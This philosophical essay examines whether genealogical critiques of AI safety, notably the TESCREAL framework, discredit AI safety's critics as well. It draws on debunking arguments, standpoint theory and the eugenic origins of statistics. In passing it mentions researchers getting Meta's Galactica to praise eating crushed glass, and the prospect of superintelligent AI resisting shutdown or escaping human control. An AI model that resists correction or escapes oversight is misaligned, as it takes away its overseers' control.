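# Whether genealogical critiques of AI safety also debunk its critics

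## What it means to debunk AI safety by its origins

AI safety is the research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. Many of its opponents dispute its arguments. Some also, or instead, criticise its origins, pointing to the movements in which the worry took shape, the ideas its founders held, and the people who fund it. Criticising an idea through its origins is called genealogical critique, and Marx and Nietzsche both practised it. The critics of AI safety have founders, movements and funders too, so if this kind of argument discredits AI safety, it may also discredit their own views.

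The computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticized AI safety's funding in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members had come to see an AI apocalypse as the world's most pressing problem, and Gebru named billionaires who had put large sums behind that view, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote. She and the philosopher Émile Torres have since argued that the ideas behind AI safety descend from early twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans with technology.

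A quick reply is that the critics' funding has a history too. Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, lists the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation as funders. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) put the initial funding at $3.7 million and included the Rockefeller Foundation among the donors. Devex reported that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations both helped fund the American eugenics movement, and the Rockefeller Foundation has announced an investigation into its role.

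Even if every one of these facts is true, a donor's biography doesn't settle whether a machine more capable than people would escape their control. That depends on how such machines work and on what people do with them. Gebru's point does weaken one kind of evidence. If donors decide which questions get researchers, the number of institutes and papers devoted to extinction is poor evidence that the danger is real. The reply about DAIR has even less to do with AI, because who pays a critic doesn't change what a model wrote. Gebru's article mentions Galactica, a language model whose public demo Meta withdrew after three days because researchers had got it to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

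### Three loose groups

Gebru belongs to AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy focused on AI's present harms, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated power. A third group, the industry optimists, are investors, executives and engineers who think AI's dangers are overstated and that it should be developed quickly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents their view in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which, according to the magazine Prospect, attacks both "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

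Industry optimists use genealogy too. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who had spent over $1 billion. The Fortune journalist Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, put this claim to Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism. Adelstein replied that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' subjects. He made the separate objection that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

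The divisions between AI safety, AI ethics and the AI optimists are not fixed. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) observes that all three possible alliances of two against one have had supporters. In a public debate in June 2023, an optimist and an AI ethicist argued together that AI poses no existential risk. Häggström would prefer safety and ethics to join forces against the optimists. Torres groups safety with the optimists, arguing that they share an ancestry.

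Gebru and Torres call that ancestry TESCREAL. According to Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the first four letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism (settling space and becoming new kinds of mind), singularitarianism (the expectation that people will fairly soon build a superhuman intelligence) and cosmism, a near-synonym of extropianism. The rest stand for rationalism, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to improve people's reasoning, effective altruism, and longtermism, the belief that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Brennan's complaint about the label is that people often hold one of these views without the others.

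The division between AI safety and AI ethics looks deeper by some measures than by others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers by their keywords and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. This is a lenient test, since a single paper with keywords from each field is enough, but it does show that the two groups are not completely separate.

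Open attacks are rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify some 3,500 AI safety and AI ethics papers by how they treat the other field. It put 95.4% under disengagement and 32 papers under "radical confrontation", meaning direct efforts to discredit the other side. The ethics papers all come from two conferences, so Gebru and Torres's article on TESCREAL, published in the journal First Monday, was not counted. Much of the argument over AI safety's origins takes place in magazines, podcasts and social media posts.

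### The form of the argument

A list of donors or ancestors is only a history. A debunking argument turns the history into a verdict on a belief, and its standard form has three lines:

1. S believes P because of cause C.
2. C would have produced the belief whether or not P is true.
3. So S's belief in P is unjustified.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls line 1 the causal premise. Line 2 spells out his epistemic premise, that the cause is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. For AI safety, let S be a student, P the claim that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and C a campus group funded by effective altruist grants. Line 2 then means that the group would have taught the student to fear AI even if AI were harmless.

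To satisfy the causal premise, it isn't enough to show that a belief has an off-track cause, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with truth. Kahane remarks that Einstein might never have gone into physics if he had had more musical talent, which is no reason to doubt relativity. The off-track cause has to leave no room for causes that do track the truth. The premise therefore fails for the student if the group merely drew attention to arguments that the student then found persuasive, or if the belief began as a way of fitting in but now rests on good reasons found later. With donors, the belief may have caused the funding. A billionaire may have hired researchers after reading the arguments and finding them convincing, and a list of grants would look the same either way. Adelstein's remark about cheating and jobs challenges this premise, since the donors did not cause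 the public's worries if those are not the worries they paid to spread.

Line 2 is the most common way of saying what makes a cause bad, but *Genealogy of Belief* (Srinivasan 2015) gives several others. Taken as a general rule about knowledge, line 2 implies that nobody knows they are not a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences, would still believe that it was not one. It is then hard to see how anyone knows that they have hands. A debunker can instead ask whether the belief is safe, meaning that S could not easily have gone wrong in a similar case. A boy who guesses that 9 + 8 = 17 is right, but his belief is not safe, because he would have guessed wrong on the next sum. A debunker can also ask whether the best explanation of the belief involves its truth. A crude version of this test is useless here because future events cannot cause present opinions, so it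 would rule out every forecast about AI, including the forecast that nothing terrible will happen.

### What a debunked belief has lost

Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) uses a bowl marked "sugar" to show how a belief can lose its justification. If you put a spoonful in your coffee and it tastes of salt, the taste is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the belief that the bowl holds sugar is false. If instead someone mentions, before you touch the bowl, that a child has been switching the labels in the kitchen, you have an undercutting defeater. The label no longer gives you a reason to believe that the bowl holds sugar, though it still may. The philosopher McGrath explains that rebutters challenge the proposition itself, while undercutters challenge its connection with the grounds for it.

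Debunking arguments supply undercutters. The campus group is like the switched label. If the argument works, the student should stop relying on what the group taught, but whether AI is dangerous remains as open as before. Going from "you believe this because of transhumanists" to "this is false" commits the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of a medical theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the theory is right, a reader who wants to reject those ideas has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. Adelstein's second answer, about wealthy people who agree, makes the same point about donors.

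Origins can still be relevant despite the genetic fallacy. Kahane holds that they matter most where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. The case for AI risk is mostly argument. Häggström sets it out as three claims: machines far better than humans at what it takes to seize power are possible, people could build them fairly soon, and such machines may pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Anyone can examine those claims without knowing who first made them. But estimating how probable each one is depends partly on judgement, and a judgement formed among like-minded friends with a sympathetic funder deserves some suspicion. Origins matter even more to someone who has not examined the claims and relies on expert opinion, because that opinion is their only evidence and its value depends on what shaped it.

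Queloz (2023), in *Debunking Concepts*, distinguishes epistemological debunking, which challenges a belief's justification, from ethical debunking, which can discredit a way of thinking because of the concerns it serves, even when the beliefs expressed in it are true. Much of the case against AI safety is ethical debunking. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build artificial general intelligence of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. That accusation could be correct even if the danger is real, so it gives a reason to watch the companies but not to lower one's estimate of the risk.

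### Four things that "you too" can mean

People who respond to a genealogical critique with a counter-genealogy, an account of the critic's own origins, may be making any of four claims. These claims require different premises and would establish different conclusions. Later sections test each one.

One claim is that the critics are hypocrites because they fault others for taking rich people's money and take it themselves. This concerns their conduct, so it doesn't affect whether their argument is sound or whether AI is dangerous. In Gebru's case, the claim also has to account for her openness about funding. Tech Brew quotes her complaint that the tech leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and DAIR planned to earn consulting income to depend less on donors.

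A stronger claim is that the critics' beliefs are equally debunked. This claim reuses the three-line argument, with an AI ethicist as S and "extinction from AI is a fantasy" as P. Häggström, who sides with AI safety, comes close to making it. Häggström argues that the ethicists who dismiss the risk offer weak counterarguments or none, and then looks for psychological causes. Speakers who regularly open their talks by dismissing science fiction may come to believe what they say. People used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may find it hard to make sense of a threat that would kill everyone. Häggström labels all this speculation, and it makes a weak causal premise. Even if the premise were true, debunking the critics would not restore the justification for AI safety's beliefs. Kahane points out that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute, in which case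 neither side wins because both have lost their justification.

Alternatively, the debunking principle may be false because it discredits too much. DAIR has studied how apartheid still shapes land use in South Africa, partly with Rockefeller money. If a eugenic past behind research were enough to discredit it, this study would be discredited too, and hardly anyone would accept that. The sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the principle. This claim conflicts with the one about equal debunking, which requires the principle to be true. A defender of AI safety cannot assert both, but can still pose a dilemma in which the principle either holds and discredits the critics too, or fails and discredits nobody.

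The last claim is that the critique undermines itself. The principle that certain origins discredit a belief is itself a belief with an origin, perhaps in a seminar or a political movement. Srinivasan warns that the debunker "risks self-defeat" because the debunker's premises about knowledge are plausibly open to the same argument. This is more serious than having one's opinions about AI debunked, since a critic could give those up and keep the argument, whereas self-undermining removes the reason for accepting the argument. It is also harder to establish, because it requires showing that belief in the principle has the kind of origin the principle treats as discrediting. A principle that covered only a narrow class of origins might not apply to itself.

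## The view that the origins discredit AI safety but not its critics

Gebru and Torres trace the movement that produced AI safety to eugenics, but they also argue that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in that movement and that it now has the power to act on them. If AI ethics differs in these respects, a critique of origins could discredit AI safety without discrediting AI ethics.

Gebru and Torres set out the full case in their 2024 First Monday article, "The TESCREAL Bundle". They asked why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all or most areas. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary (2025), they read the writings of leading figures in the field, investigative reporting on the financial ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

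### The grounds of the TESCREAL paper

The paper begins by tracing a line of descent from eugenics. The first eugenicists, who followed the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. A second wave formed in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to change people's traits within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the biologist Julian Huxley, an outspoken eugenicist, popularised the term in 1957. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres reconstructs the reasoning: anyone who hopes to perfect the human species will eventually ask why they should stop there. Gebru had expected only a loose connection between eugenics and AGI, but found what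 she considers a direct one through the computer scientist Ben Goertzel. He popularised the term AGI and, on her reading, wants to build it to create posthumans.

The movements also share members. Torres's example is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This overlap affects how much a reader should trust the movement's conclusions, because when five organisations founded by the same few people all warn of extinction, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five groups that had never met. The same applies to AI ethics, since most research collaborations in each field are between people in that field.

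Gebru and Torres then describe a shared eschatology, or set of beliefs about humanity's ultimate fate, in which an AGI with the right values would bring paradise and one with the wrong values would bring doom. They call these two sides of the same coin. Torres told Religion News Service that the parallels with Christianity extend to resurrection, since some members plan to have their bodies frozen after death.

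They also argue, with fairly good evidence, that these ideas shaped the AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic.

Finally, they say that racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the first eugenicists remain pervasive in the community. They quote leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, whom they regard as a scientific racist. They also trace the community's preoccupation with IQ to the eugenicists.

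The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit the story. Torres replied that whether it is polemical depends on who is judging. Lazar's complaint about selection is more important, because a historian who looks for links from eugenics to AGI will find them, but the resulting history does little to show how much of the field would have developed the same way without them.

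### Is the paper about whether AI is dangerous?

Gebru and Torres argue that TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI, but they concede that "not everyone associated with the goal" accepts those ideologies. An engineer may work on AGI for the salary or because the problems are interesting. A debunking argument has to establish why a particular person believes something, and their membership of a field with a certain history doesn't show this.

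Gebru and Torres's conclusion is mostly about what people should build. They urge researchers to "work on defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". A program that reads chest X-rays can be tested on chest X-rays. If a company presents a system as able to do anything, nobody can list all its uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. This is an engineering argument, and it doesn't depend on anything Huxley wrote. AI safety researchers also have little to object to in it, since many of them think that companies are building systems they can't make safe.

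Torres is, if anything, more pessimistic about AGI than many people in AI safety. In May 2026 they told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Jacobin (2025) reports Torres's charge that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. In a 2025 paper, Torres compares how three ethical positions would judge extinction by a superintelligence. On the first, the only bad thing about extinction is the way it happens; on the second, the loss of everything that might have come afterwards makes it worse; on the third, extinction is welcome. All of this concerns what people should want. The writer Ozy Brennan, themself a rationalist, objected that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death people" they have met, and that an uploaded copy with a person's memories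 and preferences might still be that person. Torres and Brennan could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether a future of uploaded minds would count as extinction.

In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres says that the framework addresses the root causes of the AGI race, while other critics address its consequences. On this reading, someone could accept the whole paper and still believe that AI may kill everyone.

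However, Gebru has also used the framework against people who warn about AI. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which she said that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with TESCREAL by writing about "rogue AI" and citing Bostrom. She made a debunking argument about the risk itself in the Truthdig conversation, when she wondered whether scientists take up such views because they want to feel important and told the audience not to "buy into this super intelligence hype".

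Bengio is a difficult case for this view. Gebru says he didn't previously belong to the bundle, so his belief can't have come from growing up in that community. She points to a conversation he had with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, but a conversation can pass on good arguments as well as bad ones. Torres recalled in the same discussion that members of the movement had struggled for years to get researchers like Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. He may have given in to their persistence, or he may have changed his mind because AI systems had improved.

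When the critique is meant to discredit the risk itself, its defenders have to explain why a similar critique wouldn't discredit their own views. The public statements of Gebru, Torres and the philosopher Alice Crary suggest four reasons: the old prejudices are still active, AI safety's backers have far more power, the critics are open about where they stand, and the people harmed by a technology may understand it better than those who build it.

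### Prejudice in the present

DAIR's link to eugenics through the Rockefeller Foundation is only historical, and nobody has shown that it affects what DAIR's researchers think today. Gebru and Torres say AI safety is different because the attitudes behind eugenics persist in it. Speaking to Midlane (2025) in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres cited a paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" as an existential risk, out of concern that less intelligent people would have more children than intelligent ones. People's current attitudes can influence their conclusions, so this reason, if true, could justify treating the two sides differently.

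It is less clear how common the attitudes are. Torres told Midlane that "pretty much everybody" in the community is an "IQ realist", but the evidence is a collection of quotations, many from leading figures. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes "they sort of pop up everywhere". Such a search will find examples in any large movement. To show that prejudice is unusually common in AI safety, someone would have to ask its members and a comparison group the same questions.

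Even if such prejudice is unusually common, its effect on reliability depends on the belief. A person who ranks populations by IQ is a poor judge of whose lives matter for the future. Torres mentions a passage in which the longtermist Nick Beckstead argues for saving lives in rich countries before lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries have more influence over the far future. A reader who suspects prejudice has good reason to recheck each premise of that argument. But contempt for the poor doesn't obviously make anyone more likely to believe that a machine will escape human control.

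The most plausible connection is the idea of intelligence. Someone who thinks that a single quantity, measured by IQ, decides who succeeds in life will find it natural that a machine with more of it would rule the world. If that picture of intelligence is wrong and came from eugenics, anyone whose fear of AI depends on it has lost some justification. Häggström's version of the case for AI risk doesn't depend on it, since it refers only to machines that are much better than humans at the things it takes to seize power. This form of the critique would therefore discredit confidence in AI risk only among people who arrived at it through that picture of intelligence.

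### Power and money

Torres told Midlane that TESCREAL matters because of its members' "political, economic and social power", even if their number is small. Few people in AI ethics run a company worth billions of dollars or advise a president.

Most of this difference concerns how much harm mistakes can do. Suppose two meteorologists are wrong equally often, but one advises a village fair and the other an airline. It makes sense to check the airline's forecasts more carefully because an error there can do far more damage. Similarly, inequality of power is a good reason for Gebru and Torres to focus on Silicon Valley instead of AI ethics, but it doesn't show that the people they criticise have worse evidence.

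Money can also affect which ideas spread, and this does bear on reliability. Torres says billionaires find in longtermism "exactly what they want to hear", that they needn't worry about the world's poor because something else matters more. Gebru similarly says Elon Musk can regard a racial discrimination case at one of his factories as a small concern compared with the fate of humanity. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, calls longtermism the main "ideological instrument" by which AI companies present their work as philanthropy. If wealthy people fund whichever theory excuses them, that theory will spread whether or not it is true, as the second line of the debunking argument requires.

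This explanation works well for the claim that building safe AGI matters more than present injustice, but badly for the claim that nobody should build AGI at all, which investors in AI don't want to hear. Crary reports that AI leaders shifted during Trump's second term from warning about AI to wholehearted enthusiasm. If so, the warnings were not what investors most needed.

Gebru replies that warnings can serve as advertising. A company will find its product easier to sell if it persuades the public that the product is dangerously intelligent. That is a reason to distrust a company that calls its own product terrifyingly powerful, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who has no such product and wants the whole industry shut down.

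### Saying where one stands

The critics are often frank about their own position. In an interview with Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, Gebru said that people in the West are taught that science and technology come "from no one's point of view", when a few people with money are carrying out what they have imagined. She said she works on technology for Tigrinya because it is her first language and she had seen how much hatred spread in it on social media. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* lists her forthcoming book as *The View from Somewhere*. Torres describes themself as a former believer in TESCREAL.

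Some longtermists may have been less open about transhumanism. According to Crary, the well-known books on longtermism by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill never mention it. If that is right, readers lacked information they could have used to judge the books' arguments.

Openness about one's position helps readers more than it improves the belief. A restaurant critic who admits that the chef is a cousin lets readers discount the review, but the admission may not make the review any less biased. Declaring a position can even seem to settle the matter, so that nobody asks how the position affected the belief.

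Like the critics, the movement's leading figures have been open about their views, which is why Gebru and Torres could use their writings. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, under that name, in 1998. Goertzel wrote a cosmist manifesto. The complaint about concealment applies at most to certain books and authors.

### Standpoint theory

"To know the harms, you don't have to have a tech background," Gebru told the Truthdig audience. She said that the people who understand the problems are often those who have lost a job to an algorithm or been surveilled by one. Her example was a student falsely accused by a university of using ChatGPT to write an essay. The student did not know how the software worked but knew that the accusation was unjust.

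Standpoint theory generalises this thought. It goes back to Marx's view that workers are better placed than owners to understand capitalism, which feminist philosophers extended to women in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), the philosopher Sandra Harding argues that research should start from the lives of marginalised people. A domestic servant, for example, has to understand the employer's habits and moods to keep the job, while the employer can get by knowing almost nothing about the servant. People at the bottom of a social arrangement also have less to gain from believing that it is natural or fair, so they are more likely to ask questions that don't occur to those at the top.

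Donna Haraway, a historian of science, made a related argument in "Situated Knowledges" (1988). She calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick" and holds that objectivity requires people to admit that they see from a particular place. Gebru's remark about technology that comes from no one's point of view is very close to this. Crary's objection to longtermism is similar. Longtermists compare quantities of wellbeing as if from outside the world, and Crary argues that many injustices are invisible from there because seeing them requires knowing the history of the institutions that cause them.

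In this theory, people have to work to achieve a standpoint, and being poor or female or Black doesn't automatically provide one. The accused student knows about one injustice, but people have to compare many cases to see that the detection software regularly makes such mistakes and to work out who profits from it. Haraway warns that views from below need critical examination like any others. Harding adds that people from dominant groups can learn to start from other people's lives. Torres, for example, partly credits their departure from longtermism to reading scholars who weren't white men.

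Standpoint theorists give an argument for privileging the perspectives of marginalised people, but it faces a difficulty that the philosopher Louise Antony has called the bias paradox. If every view is partial, it is hard to say why one is less distorted than another without appealing to the neutral view that the theory rejects. The theorist also has to know who is oppressed, and how, before knowing whose perspective to prefer, but that is one of the things the preferred perspective was meant to reveal.

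The best solution is to judge a standpoint by its results. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Gebru then tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In "Gender Shades" (2018), they reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Her experience suggested where to look, and anyone could check the measurements, including people who had never shared it. But under this solution a standpoint is no longer privileged in general and has to earn that privilege on each subject.

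Nobody can speak about extinction from experience, because nobody has lived under a superintelligence. The student's knowledge of false accusations doesn't show whether a much more capable system would resist being switched off, but it may help predict how people will behave, such as whether companies will test their products honestly. Gebru points out that OpenAI promoted its systems loudly but quietly withdrew its own detector of AI-written text. This could suggest that the company exaggerates what its technology can do, which makes superintelligence seem further away. It is also a sign that the company releases products before they work, which makes an accident seem more likely.

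The standpoint is also not always the critic's own. Gebru speaks from experience about Tigrinya, but many AI ethicists are professors who write about harms that mainly affect other people. A professor may have learned a great deal from the Kenyan workers who filtered violent text for ChatGPT. The workers' experience then supports what the professor says about that work, but not the professor's opinion that AI will never threaten humanity.

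Sandra Harding's "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine the social causes of their own beliefs as critically as those of the people they study. A critic of AI safety who relies on her theory must therefore accept a genealogy of AI ethics as well.

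## The view that the argument proves too much

Several opponents of the TESCREAL label accuse Gebru and Torres of proving too much, which means using a form of argument that would equally establish conclusions nobody accepts. In their view, a rule that discredits AI safety because of its ancestry might also discredit democracy, liberal political philosophy and much of statistics. An argument that proves too much must contain a mistake, even if the mistake is hard to find.

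In *Against TESCREALISM*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, imagines someone who wants to attack democracy but has no good objection to it. This person invents "Demotism", the family of ideologies based on rule by the people, and puts fascism, communism and democracy in it. The person then argues that Demotism has killed a great many people, so everyone should be wary of democracy. Adelstein argues that anyone can attack any idea this way, by making up a category that contains the idea and some bad things.

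The TESCREAL label may be less arbitrary than that. Brennan, who also dislikes it, concedes that it describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, but both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get very strange very quickly, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

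But Demotism isn't entirely arbitrary either, since fascists, communists and democrats all claim to act for the people. The mistake is to blame one member of a group for another's fault without asking what caused it. Communist governments killed people through secret police and one-party rule, which democracies don't have, so their record is no evidence against democracy. To use the TESCREAL grouping against AI safety, a critic has to find a fault that comes from something AI safety shares with the rest of the group. Wanting to settle the stars doesn't qualify, because someone can think a machine might resist being switched off without wanting that.

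### Rawls and eugenics

Adelstein also complains that Gebru and Torres treat "coming out of something" as transitive, so that eugenics infects every later movement. Descent is transitive, since an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor, but guilt isn't. Adelstein's example is that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather doesn't make anyone a eugenicist. If each idea draws on ten earlier ones, it has a thousand ancestors three steps back, and some of those will have had appalling authors. A commenter under *A harmful idea*, a LessWrong post about Torres's criticism of longtermism, objected that such reasoning could make everyone on Earth suspect.

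Adelstein is less convincing when defending effective altruism's origins. Adelstein says that the movement goes back to MacAskill, Ord and the philosopher Peter Singer, and that none of them is a eugenicist. Torres told the Truthdig audience that Singer's book *Should the Baby Live?* basically endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Whether that makes Singer a eugenicist depends on how the word is defined, and a defence that relies on the movement's origins being respectable will keep running into disputes like this one.

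The objection works better with an intellectual ancestor whose ideas the critics would want to keep. Adelstein picks John Rawls, perhaps the most influential liberal philosopher of the twentieth century, and asks whether "Rawls' support for eugenics" means that people should discount all his ideas.

That description of Rawls is about half right. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) says that he "shall not consider questions of eugenics", but a few sentences later he does. He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it, and says that they "want to insure for their descendants the best genetic endowment". He adds that, over time, a society should at least preserve the general level of natural abilities and "prevent the diffusion of serious defects". He proposes no programme, calls the matter speculative, and allows only measures guided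 by principles that people would consent to for the sake of their successors. If "eugenics" means only forced sterilisation, Rawls didn't support it. But Torres counts transhumanism as eugenics even when enhancement is voluntary, and by that standard Rawls seems to have supported eugenics.

The example still works after this correction. Rawls's best-known principle is that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, and his arguments for it don't depend on what he says about genes. He presents the genetic remarks as a consequence of his theory, so a reader who finds them repugnant can ask whether the theory implies them. That would be a criticism of what Rawls thought, and nobody would need to know where his ideas came from to make it.

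### Ordinary practices and progressive ancestors

Brennan compares conduct and reasoning, whereas Adelstein compares pedigrees. Torres objects to Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person is better than putting dust specks in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Brennan replies that moral philosophers invent repugnant cases all the time, such as a choice between saving one child and saving ten embryos from a burning building. Torres finds it sinister that longtermists raise money, seek influence in governments and coach people to talk to journalists, but Brennan points out that all social movements do this. Torres also worries about sacrificing present people to future ones, but anyone who accepts higher petrol prices now to keep an island above water in a hundred years has already agreed to some sacrifice of that kind.

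Brennan admits that the comparison with philosophers has a weakness. Studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel suggest that ethicists mostly ignore their theories outside the classroom, whereas rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs. A repugnant argument matters more if the person making it might act on it, so the comparison depends on what effective altruists do. Brennan has some evidence in their favor, since 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in the movement, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Bankman-Fried's fraud is evidence against them, although Brennan says the movement universally condemned it.

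In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend futurism from a left-wing position. They argue that each of the seven philosophies grouped as TESCREAL has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. According to the podcast Bungacast, where they also made their case, Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh is a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University. Early transhumanists included the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. When people on the left argue that a green economy is worth the expense, they weigh costs and benefits much as effective altruists do. Environmental philosophers have long insisted on the interests of future generations, and longtermists have reason to oppose inequality, since it may worsen conflict and climate change.

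If these examples are meant to show that the movements have better origins than critics claim, they still accept that movements should be judged by their origins. They may also fail that test, since Marxists could be drawn to eugenics too. Haldane, a Marxist, imagined in *Daedalus* (1924) a future in which a small number of superior men and women are selected as the ancestors of the next generation, who grow outside the womb.

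Hughes and Sennesh make better use of the history when they discuss Darwin. Atheists and socialists welcomed natural selection, and so did rich industrialists, who thought it justified their wealth. Because people with opposed politics embraced the theory, we can't infer its politics from who admired it, and neither group's enthusiasm was evidence about whether species evolve. Someone could say the same of the claim that AI might escape human control, which both a billionaire and a socialist can find useful.

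### Galton, Pearson and the bias audit

All of these examples leave room for argument about who counts as a eugenicist or which movement descends from which. Statistics leaves much less. To see why, it helps to write the argument from pedigree with a blank, B, for the belief under attack:

1. B descends from ideas that eugenicists developed.
2. Any belief that descends from eugenicists' ideas is unjustified.
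3. So belief in B is unjustified.

If B is "advanced AI could wipe out humanity", this argument is the crudest form of the case against AI safety. It is cruder than the standard debunking argument because it has no premise about whether the cause of the belief had any connection with the truth. B could also be "correlation and regression are sound ways to measure how two quantities vary together".

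Line 1 is true of this belief, and its genealogy is very short. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, was studying how parents pass on their traits. In an 1886 paper he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, and found that the children were on average about two-thirds as far from the average height as their parents. Parents three inches taller than average would be expected to have children about two inches taller than average. He called this regression, and his line giving the children's expected height for each parental height became the model for regression lines in general.

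Karl Pearson, Galton's disciple, supplied the formula for correlation that students still learn:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two measurements for each person or thing, such as a parent's height and a child's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The top of the fraction is large and positive when people who are above average on one measurement tend to be above average on the other. Dividing by the bottom puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. If r is 0, there is no straight-line relation between the two.

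Pearson was a committed eugenicist. He held a professorship of eugenics in London endowed by Galton's will, and in 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a statistical study of Jewish schoolchildren in the city as part of a case against Jewish immigration. By comparison, the path from Julian Huxley to a present-day worry about AI is long and indirect.

People who look for discrimination in software often use these tools. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Groups of defendants might differ in age or criminal record, so the journalists adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later offending. They did this with logistic regression, which extends the method to outcomes that fall into categories. They reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher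 risk score. Some audits don't rely on regression (for example, "Gender Shades" mainly compared error rates), but rejecting the method would mean discarding much of the evidence about biased algorithms.

Nobody in AI ethics would accept that. The argument is valid, so if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 is too. But line 3 is false, and line 1 is a matter of historical record, so line 2 must be false.

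Line 2 is also clearly flawed, because it ignores the possibility that people have acquired reasons for a belief that the prejudices of the belief's inventors couldn't affect. For example, anyone can make up data in which y rises by two whenever x rises by one, add random noise, and check that regression gives an answer close to two. This check works whatever Pearson thought about immigrants.

A defender of the rule might say that statistics is a tool, and that the rule should cover only values and goals. DAIR's summary of the TESCREAL paper does refer to the "normative framework" behind the attempt to build AGI. But the narrower rule would exempt the prediction that AI could cause extinction, which isn't a value or a goal. It would still condemn the belief that women should have access to contraception, because Margaret Sanger, who led the American campaign for it, promoted eugenics.

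A more modest rule would treat descent from eugenics as a reason to check a belief carefully. The example of statistics doesn't refute this rule, because Pearson's methods deserved checking and they passed. But a reader who adopts the rule still has to examine the arguments for AI risk, and after that, knowing where the arguments came from adds little to the assessment.

### Reductio and levelling

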